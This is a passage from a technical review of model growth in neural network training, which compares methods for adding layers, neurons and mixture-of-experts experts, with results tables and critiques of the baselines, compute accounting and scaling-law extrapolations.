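| Starting point of the new layers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (fixed network) | 82.53% |
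| Copies beside their originals, taken from averaged weights | 81.90% |
| Copies beside their originals | 81.78% |
| Stacked copies | 81.55% |
| Random weights | 80.02% |
| Copies that add nothing at first | 79.32% |

Only the method in the last row preserves the network's function when the new layers are added. *Growing Transformers*, an online overview of the research, reports that this method did 3.21 points worse than the fixed network. The effect of preservation itself is smaller, since the method did 2.46 points worse than ordinary copies in the same positions.

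Li and colleagues preserved the function by multiplying the output of each new part by a single learned number that started at zero. Only that number has a gradient in the first step, and the weights behind it learn slowly while it is small. They suggest this as one explanation for the poor result. New parts start much more slowly this way than with Bu's zeroed matrix or with Yao and colleagues' mask, which rises on a fixed schedule whether or not the new layers have learned anything. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this method than against preserving the function in general.

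New parameters don't have to preserve the network's function. Du and colleagues sped up training by stacking layers, which changes the function. A jump in loss matters little if the network recovers within a few thousand steps, but new weights that learn slowly can hold it back for much longer.

### Why new units may contribute little

Neurons added to a trained network can fail to become useful even when they don't start as copies or with zero weights. In *Shared-Weights Extender and Gradient Voting for Neural Network Expansion* (2025), Chatzis, Kordonis and colleagues trained small networks with 20, 40 or 60 ReLU neurons until they stopped improving, doubled the number of neurons, and trained for five more passes through the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 82% to 93% of the new neurons that started with ordinary random weights became inactive, meaning they output zero for every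 image. On a similar set of clothing images, 43% to 52% became inactive. An inactive ReLU neuron has no gradient, so it cannot recover.

One method ties each new neuron to the old ones for a single training step. Each old neuron gives up a small learned portion of its incoming weights, and the new neuron adds these portions to its own. The new neuron's outgoing weights start at zero. After that step, the method makes the transfer permanent and ordinary training continues. No new neurons became inactive in any of the six tests.

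In another test, a grown network reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, against 53.9% for a fixed network of the final size. On the clothing images, the fixed network did about one point better. Chatzis and colleagues did not match the compute used by the two networks. Their networks were also very small, and most language models use smoother activation functions than the ReLU, so their neurons are less likely to become permanently inactive.

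Active neurons can also learn too little. In *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) started image classifiers with 5% of the neurons in certain layers switched on, then activated more in stages. The new neurons responded to images about as strongly as those already in use, or more strongly, but had much weaker gradients, and the difference persisted as training continued.

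The new neurons were highly active partly because Lillo and Cheney switched on the ones that would fire most often. But the gradients were still weak when they chose neurons by gradient instead. This may be because a neuron's incoming gradients are proportional to its outgoing weights, as in the example above. A new neuron's outgoing weights are still at their random starting values, while the old neurons' weights have had time to adapt to the next layer. The problem got worse when neurons were added more often within the same training budget, which left each new group less time to train.

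Growth did well in this experiment despite weak gradients. On CIFAR-100, the network that grew to half of its neurons reached 54.3% accuracy, against 49.7% for the full fixed network. The result was less encouraging when Lillo and Cheney added capacity throughout a deeper network instead of only near its output. The grown network reached 58.5% accuracy, close to the 58.0% of a network they had pruned to the same size. But a simple classifier trained on the grown network's internal features reached only 45.4%, against 50.5% for the pruned network, so the added capacity had not produced more usable features.

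### Optimiser records and learning rates

The optimiser's records matter most when growth copies neurons. Yao and colleagues, who set new weights randomly, also kept the old records and started the new ones from zero. When adding layers, Bu tried either keeping the old records, copying them to the new layers, or deleting them all. All three methods reached similar final losses, but copying was less stable. Shen and colleagues rescaled the records along with the weights, but Yu and colleagues found no further gain from this after resetting the records of the new weights. Developers who have only a model's published weights must start all the records from zero.

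The learning rate must still be high enough at growth for the new weights to learn. Bu grew a one-layer or zero-layer language model to 12 layers at different points in training. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the grown network caught up with the fixed one even when it was grown about 80% of the way through the run. With a cosine schedule, it did not catch up when grown about halfway through or later, because the learning rate had already fallen. Restarting the schedule for the whole network would also raise the rate for the old weights, so Yu and colleagues raise it only for the new ones. *Growing to See* (2026), a study of vision transformers that grow by copying layers, also avoids a restart and continues the same schedule through each growth step.

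The best learning rate also tends to change with the size of the network. Mallik and colleagues studied this on an artificial regression task, where they could search for the best settings at every size. When they applied the best settings for a width of 48 to wider networks, performance got worse as the width increased, both when training from scratch and with shrink-zero-perturb. Net2Net was less sensitive, probably because the wider network starts out behaving much like the old one.

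For all three methods, adjusting the settings with μP, a set of rules that scales initial weights and learning rates with width, gave results close to the best from a full search. Bu also scaled learning rates this way and kept the same one before and after growth. Yu and colleagues have not established whether their rescaled weights meet the conditions that μP requires, so developers using their method may need to tune the learning rate again after growth.

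## Adding layers or width during training

Researchers have tested growth most often by adding layers, usually copies of layers already trained. In 2019, Gong and colleagues did this with BERT, starting with a shallow network and stacking copies of its layers in several steps until it reached full depth. For the next few years, most tests used BERT or other small models. Du and colleagues, in *Stacking Your Transformers*, knew of only one large language model that had been grown to speed up training, the 101-billion-parameter FLM-101B. Its developers had not trained a fixed version for comparison.

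### Stacking layers in language models

Du and colleagues trained language models of 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, grew them to 1.1 billion parameters and trained them on another 97.5 billion tokens. Each grown model used as much compute as a fixed 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, but processed 7.5 billion more tokens. Du and colleagues tried four ways of setting the new parameters, each once with extra layers and once with extra width. The table gives the final training loss, which was 2.204 for the fixed model.

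| New parameters | Extra layers | Extra width |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of trained weights | 2.151 | 2.209 |
| Learned combinations of trained weights | 2.156 | 2.233 |
| Zeros | 2.161 | 2.249 |
| Random values | 2.258 | 2.227 |

Three of the four ways of adding layers beat the fixed model, but none of the ways of adding width did. Copying neurons roughly matched the fixed model. With the other three ways of adding width, a fixed model could reach the same loss with 14% to 18% less compute. The symmetry lock that Yu and colleagues described can't fully explain this, because random new neurons don't start as copies and did no better.

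Du and colleagues then used only stacking, and grew larger models from a quarter of their final depth. The 7-billion-parameter model had a 54.6% speed-up measured against a fixed run of 300 billion tokens. The speed-up was also large against shorter stretches of the same run, at 40.8% for 160 billion tokens, 55.3% for 220 billion and 53.8% for 280 billion. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 48.6% at 180 billion tokens and 54.5% at 240 billion.

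The gain shrank in a much longer run. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 750 billion tokens, had a speed-up of 53.1% at first, then 33.7%, then 31.0%. Du and colleagues fitted a curve to the difference in loss and concluded that the difference would still be substantial after 8 trillion tokens, but this extrapolates to more than ten times the length of the run.

The compute saved by starting with a small model can't explain gains of this size. Du and colleagues grew the 7-billion-parameter model after 10 billion tokens, about 3% of the run. Starting small saved at most the compute needed to train the full-size model on 7.5 billion tokens. Yet the grown model reached the fixed model's final loss with about 106 billion fewer tokens. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come after growth, when the stacked model learned faster than the fixed one had. Copies of trained layers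 may be a better starting point for a deep network than random weights, unless the fixed model was a weak baseline.

### Tuning both networks

To reduce the risk of a weak baseline, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, searched separately for each design's best training settings, number of tokens per parameter and way to change the learning rate with size. They trained on web text without repeating any of it, and compared the designs at equal compute, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs.

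Their fixed transformer has an opening group of layers, two middle groups and a closing group. The grown version starts the same way and later adds copies of the two middle groups, so that it has four middle groups. A network with a width of 1,024 grows from 11 layers to 17, and from 240 million parameters to 320 million.

The fixed network needed 1.09 times as much compute to reach the grown network's loss at the bottom of the range and 1.16 times as much at the top, so growth saved 8% of the compute at the bottom and 14% at the top. These savings are far below the 35% that Du and colleagues found at 7 billion parameters, and close to the 5% to 11% that scaling laws allow if the only benefit is that early training uses less compute. But those laws give the same saving at every compute budget, and here it rose with compute. If the rise continues, growth saves a larger share of compute in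 large runs than in small ones, and something besides the lower compute of early training must be contributing.

The paper's main figure of 1.55 times is larger because it compares the grown network with a plain transformer. That figure includes the benefits of a deeper shape and of an extra operation between groups, which normalizes the values and adds back the first group's output. Growing the network gave about the same factor of improvement with or without this operation, so the two improvements are separate.

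Chen and colleagues also grew a model from 5.0 billion to 7.4 billion parameters, using 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Its loss was slightly lower than their fitted curve predicted, which supports their claim that the gain persists at larger scales. They estimate that a plain transformer would need 1.8 times as much compute to match it. They had not trained a plain transformer with that much compute, so the estimate relies on extending the plain transformer's curve to about eight times the compute of the largest run they had fitted.

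With equal training compute, the grown networks did best when they started smaller than the fixed ones and were trained on more tokens per parameter. They still ended somewhat larger, so they take more compute to run. The best time to grow was between half and four-fifths of the way through training. The exact time hardly mattered, since using one growth time for every size changed the loss by less than 0.002.

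### Spending the saved compute on repeated layers

A dense network that grows normally can't match a fixed one on tokens, compute and final size at once. *UpLoop* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using the saved compute later in the same run. Its network has 4 layers for the first 9.7% of the tokens, 8 layers until 23.0% and 16 layers until 44.3%. For the rest of the run, every token passes through the middle four layers twice, so the network does the computation of 20 layers with the parameters of 16.

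The computation saved in the early stages roughly equals the computation added later. The 4-layer stage skips 12 layers for 9.7% of the tokens, and the 8-layer stage skips 8 layers for 13.3%. Together they save an average of about 2.2 layers per token over the whole run (12 × 9.7% + 8 × 13.3%). Repeating four layers for the last 55.7% of the tokens adds about 2.2 layers per token (4 × 55.7%).

Liang and colleagues trained models of 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 100 tokens per parameter. At each size, UpLoop's loss on held-out text was 0.034 to 0.039 lower than the fixed network's. They then trained several other networks at the smallest size, which help separate the effect of growth from that of repeating layers. Tokens and compute in the table are relative to the fixed 16-layer network.

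| Run | Layers stored | Layers run at the end | Tokens | Compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16 | 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.777 |
| Fixed, deeper, fewer tokens | 20 | 20 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 2.761 |
| Repeated layers from the start | 16 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.759 |
| Grown, no repeated layers, more tokens | 16 | 16 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.751 |
| UpLoop | 16 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.743 |
| Fixed, deeper | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.739 |

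The grown network without repeated layers gives the cleanest test of growth, because it has the same compute and final size as the fixed network. Growing saved enough compute to train on 20% more text, and the loss was 0.026 lower. Using 20% more compute to train a deeper fixed network lowered the loss by 0.038. Growth therefore lowered the loss about as much as 13% more compute would have, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues found.

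Growth alone also produced about three-quarters of UpLoop's improvement. The remaining difference, 0.008, is hard to interpret because each figure comes from a single run. UpLoop needed 17% less text than the network that only grew, a clear advantage for developers who are short of text. Its main drawback is that the finished model takes about 1.2 times as much compute per token to run as the fixed 16-layer network.

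On 22 tests of knowledge, language and reasoning, UpLoop raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average score from 23.0 to 27.5. More than half of that increase came from two tests in which the model reads five variable assignments and reports the value of one. Accuracy rose from 58% to 91% on one and from 67% to 91% on the other. UpLoop did slightly worse than the fixed model on three of the four tests of recalling facts without a passage to read.

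Liang and colleagues traced part of the gain on variable assignments to the repeated layers. When they blocked attention to the correct value during the second pass, accuracy fell by 14.5 percentage points more than when they blocked attention to an unrelated value. Blocking attention to the correct value during the first pass made no difference. These tests are therefore better evidence about repeating layers than about growth.

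### Starting from no layers at all

Bu reports a much larger saving than any of these. The largest model in that study, a language model based on GPT-2, grows to 60 layers and 7 billion parameters. It starts with 0.15 billion parameters and no layers, only the weights that turn each token into a list of numbers and turn the final numbers into probabilities. Without layers to combine information from different tokens, it can predict the next token only from the current one and its position. Another version starts with one layer and 0.27 billion parameters.

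Bu trains the small model for 480,000 steps, adds the missing layers all at once, and trains the full model for the last 120,000. The grown model's final loss on held-out text was within 0.2% of that of a 7-billion-parameter model trained at full size for all 600,000 steps. In a smaller pair of runs, with a 12-layer final model of 124 million parameters, the difference was under 0.5%. In each comparison, the two models had the same final size and trained for the same number of steps on the same number of tokens, but they used different amounts of compute. Counting both stages, the 7-billion-parameter run that started with no layers used about 22% of the fixed run's FLOPs, a reduction of about 78%, which Bu rounds to 80%.

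#### Mixing time

Bu chose when to grow by measuring the mixing time, which is how long a network must train after growth before its loss is about the same as the fixed network's loss at the same step. In tests on 12-layer models, the mixing time was about 30,000 steps, or 16 billion tokens, and it hardly changed with the step at which the network grew, as long as the learning rate stayed constant. Growth can therefore happen as late as one mixing time before the learning rate starts to fall. In the long runs, the learning rate stayed constant for 528,000 steps, so Bu allowed about 40,000 steps for mixing and grew the network at step 480,000.

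Developers can estimate the mixing time with two short runs, one of a fixed network and one of a network grown just after the learning rate finishes rising. They can stop both runs when their losses match.

Bu found that mixing depends on the amount of text rather than the number of steps. When the batch size quadrupled after growth, the network reached a similar final loss in far fewer steps. But the amount of text needed seems to vary between setups. The 7-billion-parameter model nearly caught up even though it used small batches and trained on only about 8 billion tokens after growth, half of what the 12-layer models needed.

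Bu also found little reason to begin with more than one layer or to grow in several steps. Models that began with six layers caught up about as well as those that began with one, but they took much more compute. Growing from no layers to 2 and then to 12 was no better than growing to 12 directly.

#### What the short fixed run shows

Bu's shortened fixed run, which trained for only 120,000 steps with the same shape of learning-rate schedule, ended with a clearly higher loss than the grown model, so the small stage did contribute something. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this comparison is close to one at equal compute, because the small stage used so little of it.

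However, the short fixed run is a weak baseline. It trained 7 billion parameters on about 8 billion tokens, or roughly one token per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues used about 20 for Chinchilla. At 20 tokens per parameter, the grown run's compute could train a fixed model with about 1.7 billion parameters on 35 billion tokens. The experiment doesn't show whether the grown model would beat this smaller model.

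#### The repeated corpus

Bu also trained on a small corpus, OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter runs used 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step for 600,000 steps, or about 39 billion tokens, so they went through the corpus more than four times. The 12-layer runs used 512 sequences per step, or about 315 billion tokens in total, and went through it about 35 times.

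This matters because growing at 80% of the run means that most of the text is used to train a model that can learn very little from it. A model with no layers can learn which tokens tend to follow which, but not the facts in a document or how one sentence relates to the next. If the text never repeats, the full model never trains on the first 80% of it. In Bu's largest run, the small model had gone through the corpus about three and a half times before growth, and nearly all the text the full model trained on afterwards came from the same documents. In the smaller run, the full model made another seven passes.

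Repetition also holds back the fixed model, since a large network learns less from a document with each repeat and may eventually overfit. Much of the compute that growth saved would therefore have gone towards training a large model on the same text several times. The results show that growth can save a lot of compute when a developer trains repeatedly on a small amount of text, but not that a developer with enough fresh text would get a similar saving.

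Bu's other evidence, a scaling law fitted to models of different sizes, has the same problem. According to this law, grown models need three to five times less compute than fixed ones to reach the same loss, and the advantage increases with model size. Because the runs include fixed models of several sizes, they partly answer the objection about the weak baseline. But the dense models, from 0.25 billion to 2 billion parameters, all trained on 50 tokens per parameter, so the smallest went through the corpus about 1.4 times and the largest about 11 times. The advantage may have increased because the models got larger, or because the text repeated more often.

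Chen and colleagues avoided repeated text and measured a saving of at most 14%. They also grew their networks much less, by about half their depth rather than from nothing, so Bu's method could still save more. But their result makes repeated text a plausible explanation for a good part of the difference.

### Making the text harder as the network grows

In *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining*, Singh, Band and Adeli (2025) found that growing a language model during training made it worse unless the training text changed as the model grew. Their largest models had 1.2 billion parameters in 16 layers. They gave every run the compute needed to train the full model on 2.5 billion tokens. The grown models started with 8 layers, reached 16 in three steps, and spent 40% of their compute at the final size. In their own method, each step added randomly initialized layers,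 and only those layers trained for the first fifth of the new stage.

They also used a small classifier to sort the text into three levels, roughly high school, undergraduate and graduate. In the full method, the share of graduate-level text rose from 25% in the first stage to 80% in the last. The table gives the average accuracy on five tests of reasoning, science questions and sentence completion, and the perplexity on a varied collection of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

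| Run | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, shuffled text | 37.4% | 20.8 |
| Fixed, text from easy to hard | 37.3% | 21.9 |
| Grown with random layers, shuffled text | 34.2% | 29.5 |
| Grown with copied layers, shuffled text | 33.6% | 27.6 |
| Grown with random layers, text from easy to hard | 39.1% | 25.3 |

Growth alone lowered accuracy by three to four points, and ordering the text did not help the fixed model, but combining the two raised accuracy by almost two points. When Singh and colleagues reversed the order, so that the text became easier as the model grew, the grown model did worse than the fixed one. This suggests that matching the text's difficulty to the model's size matters, not just ordering the text.

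Even with ordered text, the grown model had a worse perplexity than the fixed model. The difference corresponds to about 0.2 in loss, which is very large compared with the gaps in the other comparisons. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain. When Singh and colleagues repeated the two main runs with three random seeds, the grown model averaged 35.9% and the fixed one 33.3%, with a standard error of 1.6 points for the grown model. Both averages were three or four points below the scores in the table, a larger change than the gain itself.

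In a longer experiment with eight times the compute, the grown model scored 42.3%, against 38.4% for the fixed model with shuffled text and 39.7% with ordered text. It also had the lowest perplexity. But the fixed model with shuffled text had a perplexity of 26.3, worse than the 20.8 it reached with an eighth of the compute. A model that trains on eight times as many tokens should do much better, so the longer fixed run was probably a poor baseline.

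The failure of growth alone is surprising because 1.2 billion parameters is far too many for 2.5 billion tokens, and starting small should help most in that case. One possible reason is that the new layers had too little time to train. Singh and colleagues also reset the optimiser's state at each growth step. Their results show that saving compute in a small stage brings little benefit if the larger network makes poor use of what the smaller one learned.

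### Letting training choose the size

Growth can also serve to find the right size, rather than to save compute. Li (2026), in *NGN*, arranges a network's building blocks in a fixed order and uses one learned number, t, to set how many are active. Each block k, counting from zero, has its output multiplied by

gate = sigmoid(β(t − k + 0.5)),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the gate switches off. With t = 3 and β = 10, blocks 0 to 3 have gates above 0.99 and block 4 has a gate below 0.01. Training raises t when another block would lower the loss by enough to outweigh a penalty on size. At the end, Li discards the blocks beyond the boundary.

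Li then trained fixed networks of the same final sizes from scratch. On a simple curve-fitting task, with 50 random seeds, the fixed networks were usually slightly better. On three image tests and one that classifies linked documents, the two kinds of network scored within half a point of each other. On TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, the fixed networks had a 1% to 5% lower loss in all four comparisons, though each came from a single run. In three of the four, more than half of the gap appeared only when Li discarded the blocks beyond the boundary, so growth itself caused only part of the gap.

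This comparison matches final size but not compute. Li's software creates all the candidate blocks before training and runs them throughout, so growing the network saves no compute. The experiment therefore tests whether a network that gains capacity gradually ends up as good as one that had it from the start. The growing network is usually slightly worse. Li presents automatic size selection as the benefit, which could still save compute for a developer who would otherwise train many fixed networks to find the right size.

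### Width in image classifiers

Yuan, Savarese and Maire (2023) had more success with width in *Accelerated Training via Incrementally Growing Neural Networks*, and report that their grown networks can outperform fixed ones. They started with image classifiers a quarter of the final width and widened them in eight steps. To avoid the problems of plain copying, they added new neurons in pairs whose outputs cancel at first, with a little noise to make them differ, and gave each group of neurons its own learning rate. The grown and fixed networks had the same final size and trained for the same number of epochs, but the grown ones used 52% to 55% as much compute.

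| Images | Network | Fixed | Grown | Grown by copying (Net2Net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 92.62% | 92.53% | 91.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 92.14% | 92.34% | 91.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 92.27% | 92.01% | 90.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 78.36% | 78.12% | 76.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | 72.59% | 73.26% | 71.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet | 72.13% | 71.53% | 70.01% |

The grown networks beat the fixed ones only for VGG, an older design with many more parameters than the others. For ResNet and MobileNet they were slightly worse, by 0.1 to 0.6 points. Most of these differences are close to the variation between random seeds, so the grown networks are better described as about as accurate as the fixed ones for half the compute than as more accurate. The method is clearly better than copying neurons, which lost 0.4 to 2.1 points compared with the fixed networks. The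 grown and fixed networks were trained for the same number of passes through the data, so the results don't show how much accuracy a fixed network would have lost if it had trained for half as long.

Repeated passes over the data probably help here as well. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on the same 50,000 images 160 times. Under Yuan and colleagues' schedule, about 26 of those passes came after the network reached full width, so even the last neurons added could learn from every image many times. When a language model trains on each document only once, new neurons can learn only from the remaining text, which may partly explain why Du and colleagues found no gain from width.

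## Adding experts as data accumulates

Extra experts don't add FLOPs as long as the router still sends each token to the same number of experts, so growing a mixture of experts can save only GPU time and memory. The time saved depends on how much the extra experts slow training.

Jin and colleagues measured the 1.72-fold slow-down in a network with 4 billion active parameters. In a network with 1.1 billion, the size they used for their main run, the same increase in experts made each step only 1.08 times as long, so there was little time to save.

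### Experts as memory

Jin and colleagues think of each expert as a unit of memory that stores patterns from some part of the data. Early in training, the network has processed too little text to fill many experts, so they propose starting with a few and adding more as it processes more. They trained fixed networks with 2 to 256 experts and found that more experts consistently improved accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the network must answer from memory. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, extra experts clearly helped only when the network had enough total parameters.

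The argument for growth also depends on extra experts helping little at first. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) fitted a scaling law to more than 280 runs with different numbers of experts. It has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' law, but N counts only active parameters and the constants depend on the number of experts. For a dense network, the exponent is 0.182 in the size term and 0.197 in the data term. For a network that uses one of 16 experts on each token, the exponents are 0.162 and 0.249, so its data term shrinks faster as tokens increase. The table gives the loss under this law for 1.1 billion active parameters.

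| Tokens | Dense | 16 experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.975 | 2.974 | 0.001 |
| 10 billion | 2.640 | 2.557 | 0.083 |
| 80 billion | 2.444 | 2.340 | 0.104 |

The extra experts barely help after 1 billion tokens but help considerably after 10 billion. The gain then levels off at about 0.10. This supports starting with few experts, but only for the first few billion tokens.

More text does not always make extra experts more useful. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares networks with 590 million active parameters trained on 12 languages or on 200. After 4 billion tokens, going from 1 expert to 32 lowered the loss by 0.168 with 12 languages and by 0.162 with 200. After 32 billion tokens, the gain had fallen to 0.110 with 12 languages and risen to 0.196 with 200. The number of experts a network can use therefore seems to depend on the variety of the text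 as well as the amount.

### How long to spend at each size

Jin and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to small runs on their own data and used it to plan the main run. The network began with 8 experts per layer, all of them active, which made it equivalent to a dense network. The number of experts per layer then doubled four times, to 128.

To set the length of each stage, they looked for the best number of tokens, D, for each number of experts. Their main text defines this as the D with the lowest loss, given N = 1.1 billion active parameters and a compute budget F = 6ND. But fixing N and F also fixes D at F/(6N), which leaves nothing to choose. Letting F vary doesn't help, because the loss keeps falling as D rises, so there is no best value.

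The version in their appendix does have a solution. It lets N, the number of active parameters, vary as well, and finds the best N and D (the number of training tokens) for every compute budget. It then takes the D from the budget at which the best N is 1.1 billion. This D rises from 4.85 billion tokens for 8 experts to 20.6 billion for 128. Ludziejewski and colleagues' constants give about 6.4 billion for a dense network and 25 billion for 16 experts, so the rise is roughly fourfold in both fits.

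Jin and colleagues set the length of each stage to the difference between consecutive values, then scaled up all five stages to total 1.92 trillion tokens.

| Experts per layer | Best run length (tokens) | Share of the run | Tokens in the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.85 billion | 23.5% | 452 billion |
| 16 | 6.80 billion | 9.5% | 182 billion |
| 32 | 10.20 billion | 16.5% | 317 billion |
| 64 | 14.70 billion | 21.8% | 419 billion |
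| 128 | 20.60 billion | 28.6% | 550 billion |

Stretching the schedule is the weak step, because it makes every stage 93 times as long as calculated, and nothing in the law implies that the same proportions suit a much longer run. Without the stretching, the network would have reached 128 experts after 14.7 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through the main run.

The calculation also ignores that extra experts slow training down, which is the only reason to delay adding them. The law measures compute in FLOPs, and extra experts don't add any. With Ludziejewski and colleagues' constants, a network with 16 experts has a lower loss than a dense one of the same active size from about 1 billion tokens onwards, so if only FLOPs mattered, the network should have nearly all its experts from the start. Balancing loss against GPU-hours would also require the step times. Jin and colleagues' shares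 are a reasonable guess at a schedule that does this, but the law does not show that they are the best.

### The main run

Jin and colleagues compared the grown network with three fixed ones, all with 1.1 billion active parameters and trained on 1.92 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and text in several languages. Their introduction describes the middle fixed network as having 64 experts, but their experiment description and results tables give 32, which is almost certainly right. In a separate test, networks grown from 16 to 32 experts finished with losses of 1.069 to 1.076, slightly above the loss of the fixed 32-expert network. That fits the 1.065 reported for the middle network.

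The table gives the final training loss and the accuracy on three tests. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

| Network | Loss | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 32 experts | 1.065 | 52.0% | 51.3% | 27.5% |
| Grown, 8 to 128 experts | 1.017 | 56.3% | 57.1% | 33.8% |
| Fixed, 128 experts | 0.994 | 57.4% | 64.7% | 39.1% |

The grown network closed about two-thirds of the gap in loss between the fixed networks with 32 and 128 experts. Jin and colleagues report that it used 10% fewer GPU-hours than the 128-expert network. But the two used the same number of FLOPs and finished at the same size, so at equal compute the fixed network's loss was 0.023 lower.

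The fixed 128-expert network also did better on 13 of the 15 tests, though usually by only a point or two. Jin and colleagues highlight the 7.6-point gap on GSM8K and suggest that reasoning skills take time to develop across the full set of experts. The 5.3-point gap on TriviaQA is slightly larger relative to the scores, and the grown network also did clearly worse on Natural Questions, another test of factual recall (13.4% against 16.3%). These results fit poorly with the idea that experts serve as memory, because extra experts should then help most with recalling facts. One likely reason is that half of the final experts were added after the network had processed 71% of the text, so they could not directly store anything from that part.

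The 10% saving is also hard to reconcile with the measured step times. If a step with 128 experts takes 1.08 times as long as a step with 8, training with 8 experts for the whole run would save only 7%. The grown network had 128 experts for 29% of its training tokens, so it should have saved at most about 5%. The step times in the main run may have differed from those in the separate measurement, or the GPU-hours may include something other than training steps.

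### A fixed run with the same GPU-hours

The fixed 128-expert network would have to train on 10% fewer tokens to match the grown run's GPU-hours. Jin and colleagues trained all their fixed networks on the full 1.92 trillion tokens, but the scaling law allows a rough estimate of how a shorter run would have done.

Training the fixed network on 10% fewer tokens would raise its loss from 0.994 to about 0.998, still well below the grown network's 1.017. This estimate assumes that GPU-hours are proportional to tokens, that the shorter run still lowers its learning rate at the end, and that the data term is as large as Ludziejewski and colleagues' constants make it for 16 experts with one active, the same ratio as 128 to 8. The data term is then about 0.145 after 1.92 trillion tokens and 0.149 after 10% fewer. By the same calculation, the fixed network could train on about 45% fewer tokens before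 its loss rose to the grown network's.

This extends the law far beyond the data it was fitted to. The main run had 24 times as many tokens as Ludziejewski and colleagues' longest run, and they warn that the law fits less well when a network trains on very many tokens per parameter. They also used different text, since their estimate of a perfect predictor's loss, 1.36, is higher than the losses that Jin and colleagues reached. But the law's estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the outcome. Cutting the tokens by 10% raises the data term by about 2.7%, so for the fixed network to lose, its data term would have to be 0.86 out of a total loss of 0.994.

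Growth would save more time in a larger network. The same schedule would save about 19% of the GPU-hours with 4 billion active parameters, if the slow-down increased evenly with each doubling of the experts. That is still far less than 45%, so growth would be worthwhile only if the gap in loss were also smaller.

### How new experts join the network

At each growth step, Jin and colleagues gave the new experts random weights and added random weights to the router so that it could choose them. They also reset all the router's biases, the numbers it adds to each expert's score to keep the load balanced, to zero. Finally, they cleared the optimiser's records and raised the learning rate again from a low value over 500 steps.

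The loss jumped each of the four times the network grew and took roughly 10,000 training steps to recover. The run lasted 240,000 steps, so recovery took up to a sixth of training. The stage with 16 experts lasted only about 23,000 steps, and recovery took nearly half of it.

One experiment compared three ways of growing from 16 to 32 experts. Giving the new experts and router entries random weights while keeping the old biases caused the smallest jump in loss. Resetting the biases as well caused a larger one, because the router lost what it had learned about balancing the load. Copying old experts and their router entries caused the largest jump but also the quickest recovery. The jump may be large because an expert and its copy get the same score, so a token that used eight different experts can end up using four experts twice.

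All three methods reached similar final losses, well below that of a fixed network with 16 experts. Keeping the optimiser's records also made little difference after the first 500 steps. Jin and colleagues therefore chose random weights with zero biases for simplicity. Their run was long enough to recover from the jumps, but a method that recovers faster may matter more in a short run.

The router did send tokens to the new experts. Jin and colleagues measured how unevenly it spread tokens across experts, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (everything sent to one expert). The grown network scored 0.50 and the fixed one 0.44, with most of the difference in the middle layers.

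### When extra experts slow training more

Growth did better where extra experts took more resources to train. In *Expert Upcycling*, Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2026) grew a network from 32 to 64 experts, or from 7 billion to 13 billion total parameters, two-thirds of the way through training. As in the main run above, the number of active parameters did not change.

| Network | Validation loss | GPU-hours |
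|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 32 experts | 1.339 | 21,168 |
| Grown, 32 to 64 experts | 1.305 | 27,888 |
| Fixed, 64 experts | 1.308 | 41,328 |

The grown network matched the fixed 64-expert network with 32% fewer GPU-hours, including the hours it spent at the smaller size. It also matched or beat the fixed network on four of six representative tests and closed most of the gap on the other two. A fixed network trained on 32% fewer tokens would almost certainly have had a higher loss, so the grown network does better at equal GPU-hours. It also does better at equal FLOPs, but its loss is only 0.003 lower.

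The saving is large because doubling the number of experts made each step 1.9 times as long, from about 2.2 to 4.2 seconds. Jin and colleagues multiplied the number of experts by 16 and measured a slow-down of only 1.08 times at their smaller size, using software they had heavily optimised for this kind of training. The saving that Dwivedi and colleagues found therefore depends on their hardware and software, and a developer whose system handles many experts efficiently would save much less.

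The difference in loss is harder to explain. Both networks spent roughly the first 70% of training with at most half of their final experts. But Jin and colleagues started with one-sixteenth of the final number and grew in four steps, while Dwivedi and colleagues doubled once. The two groups also initialized new experts differently. Dwivedi and colleagues copied trained experts along with their router entries, and the loss rose by less than 0.01 when the network grew.

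Copied experts are less likely than copied neurons to stay identical, because the router can send them different tokens. Dwivedi and colleagues added a little noise to the biases of the copies, so that the router chose them slightly differently from the start. Their load balancing also ensured that every copy received some tokens. Once two copies process different tokens, their gradients differ, and the copies become more different. When training continued only briefly after growth, giving more copies to the most important experts, as measured by their gradients, closed more than three times as much of the gap to the fixed network as copying every expert equally.

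Dwivedi and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how much worse a grown network can do than a fixed one. The limit includes a penalty for training at the smaller size, equal to the share of training spent there (weighted by the learning rate) times the difference between the best losses the two sizes could reach. It also includes a gain if the new experts start closer to their best values than random weights would. The derivation assumes a much simpler kind of optimisation than neural networks involve, and the limit applies to the average loss over the whole run rather than the final loss. It explains why a late or very large growth step is risky, but it can't predict whether a grown network will perform as well as a fixed one by the end of training.

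### Growing only at the start

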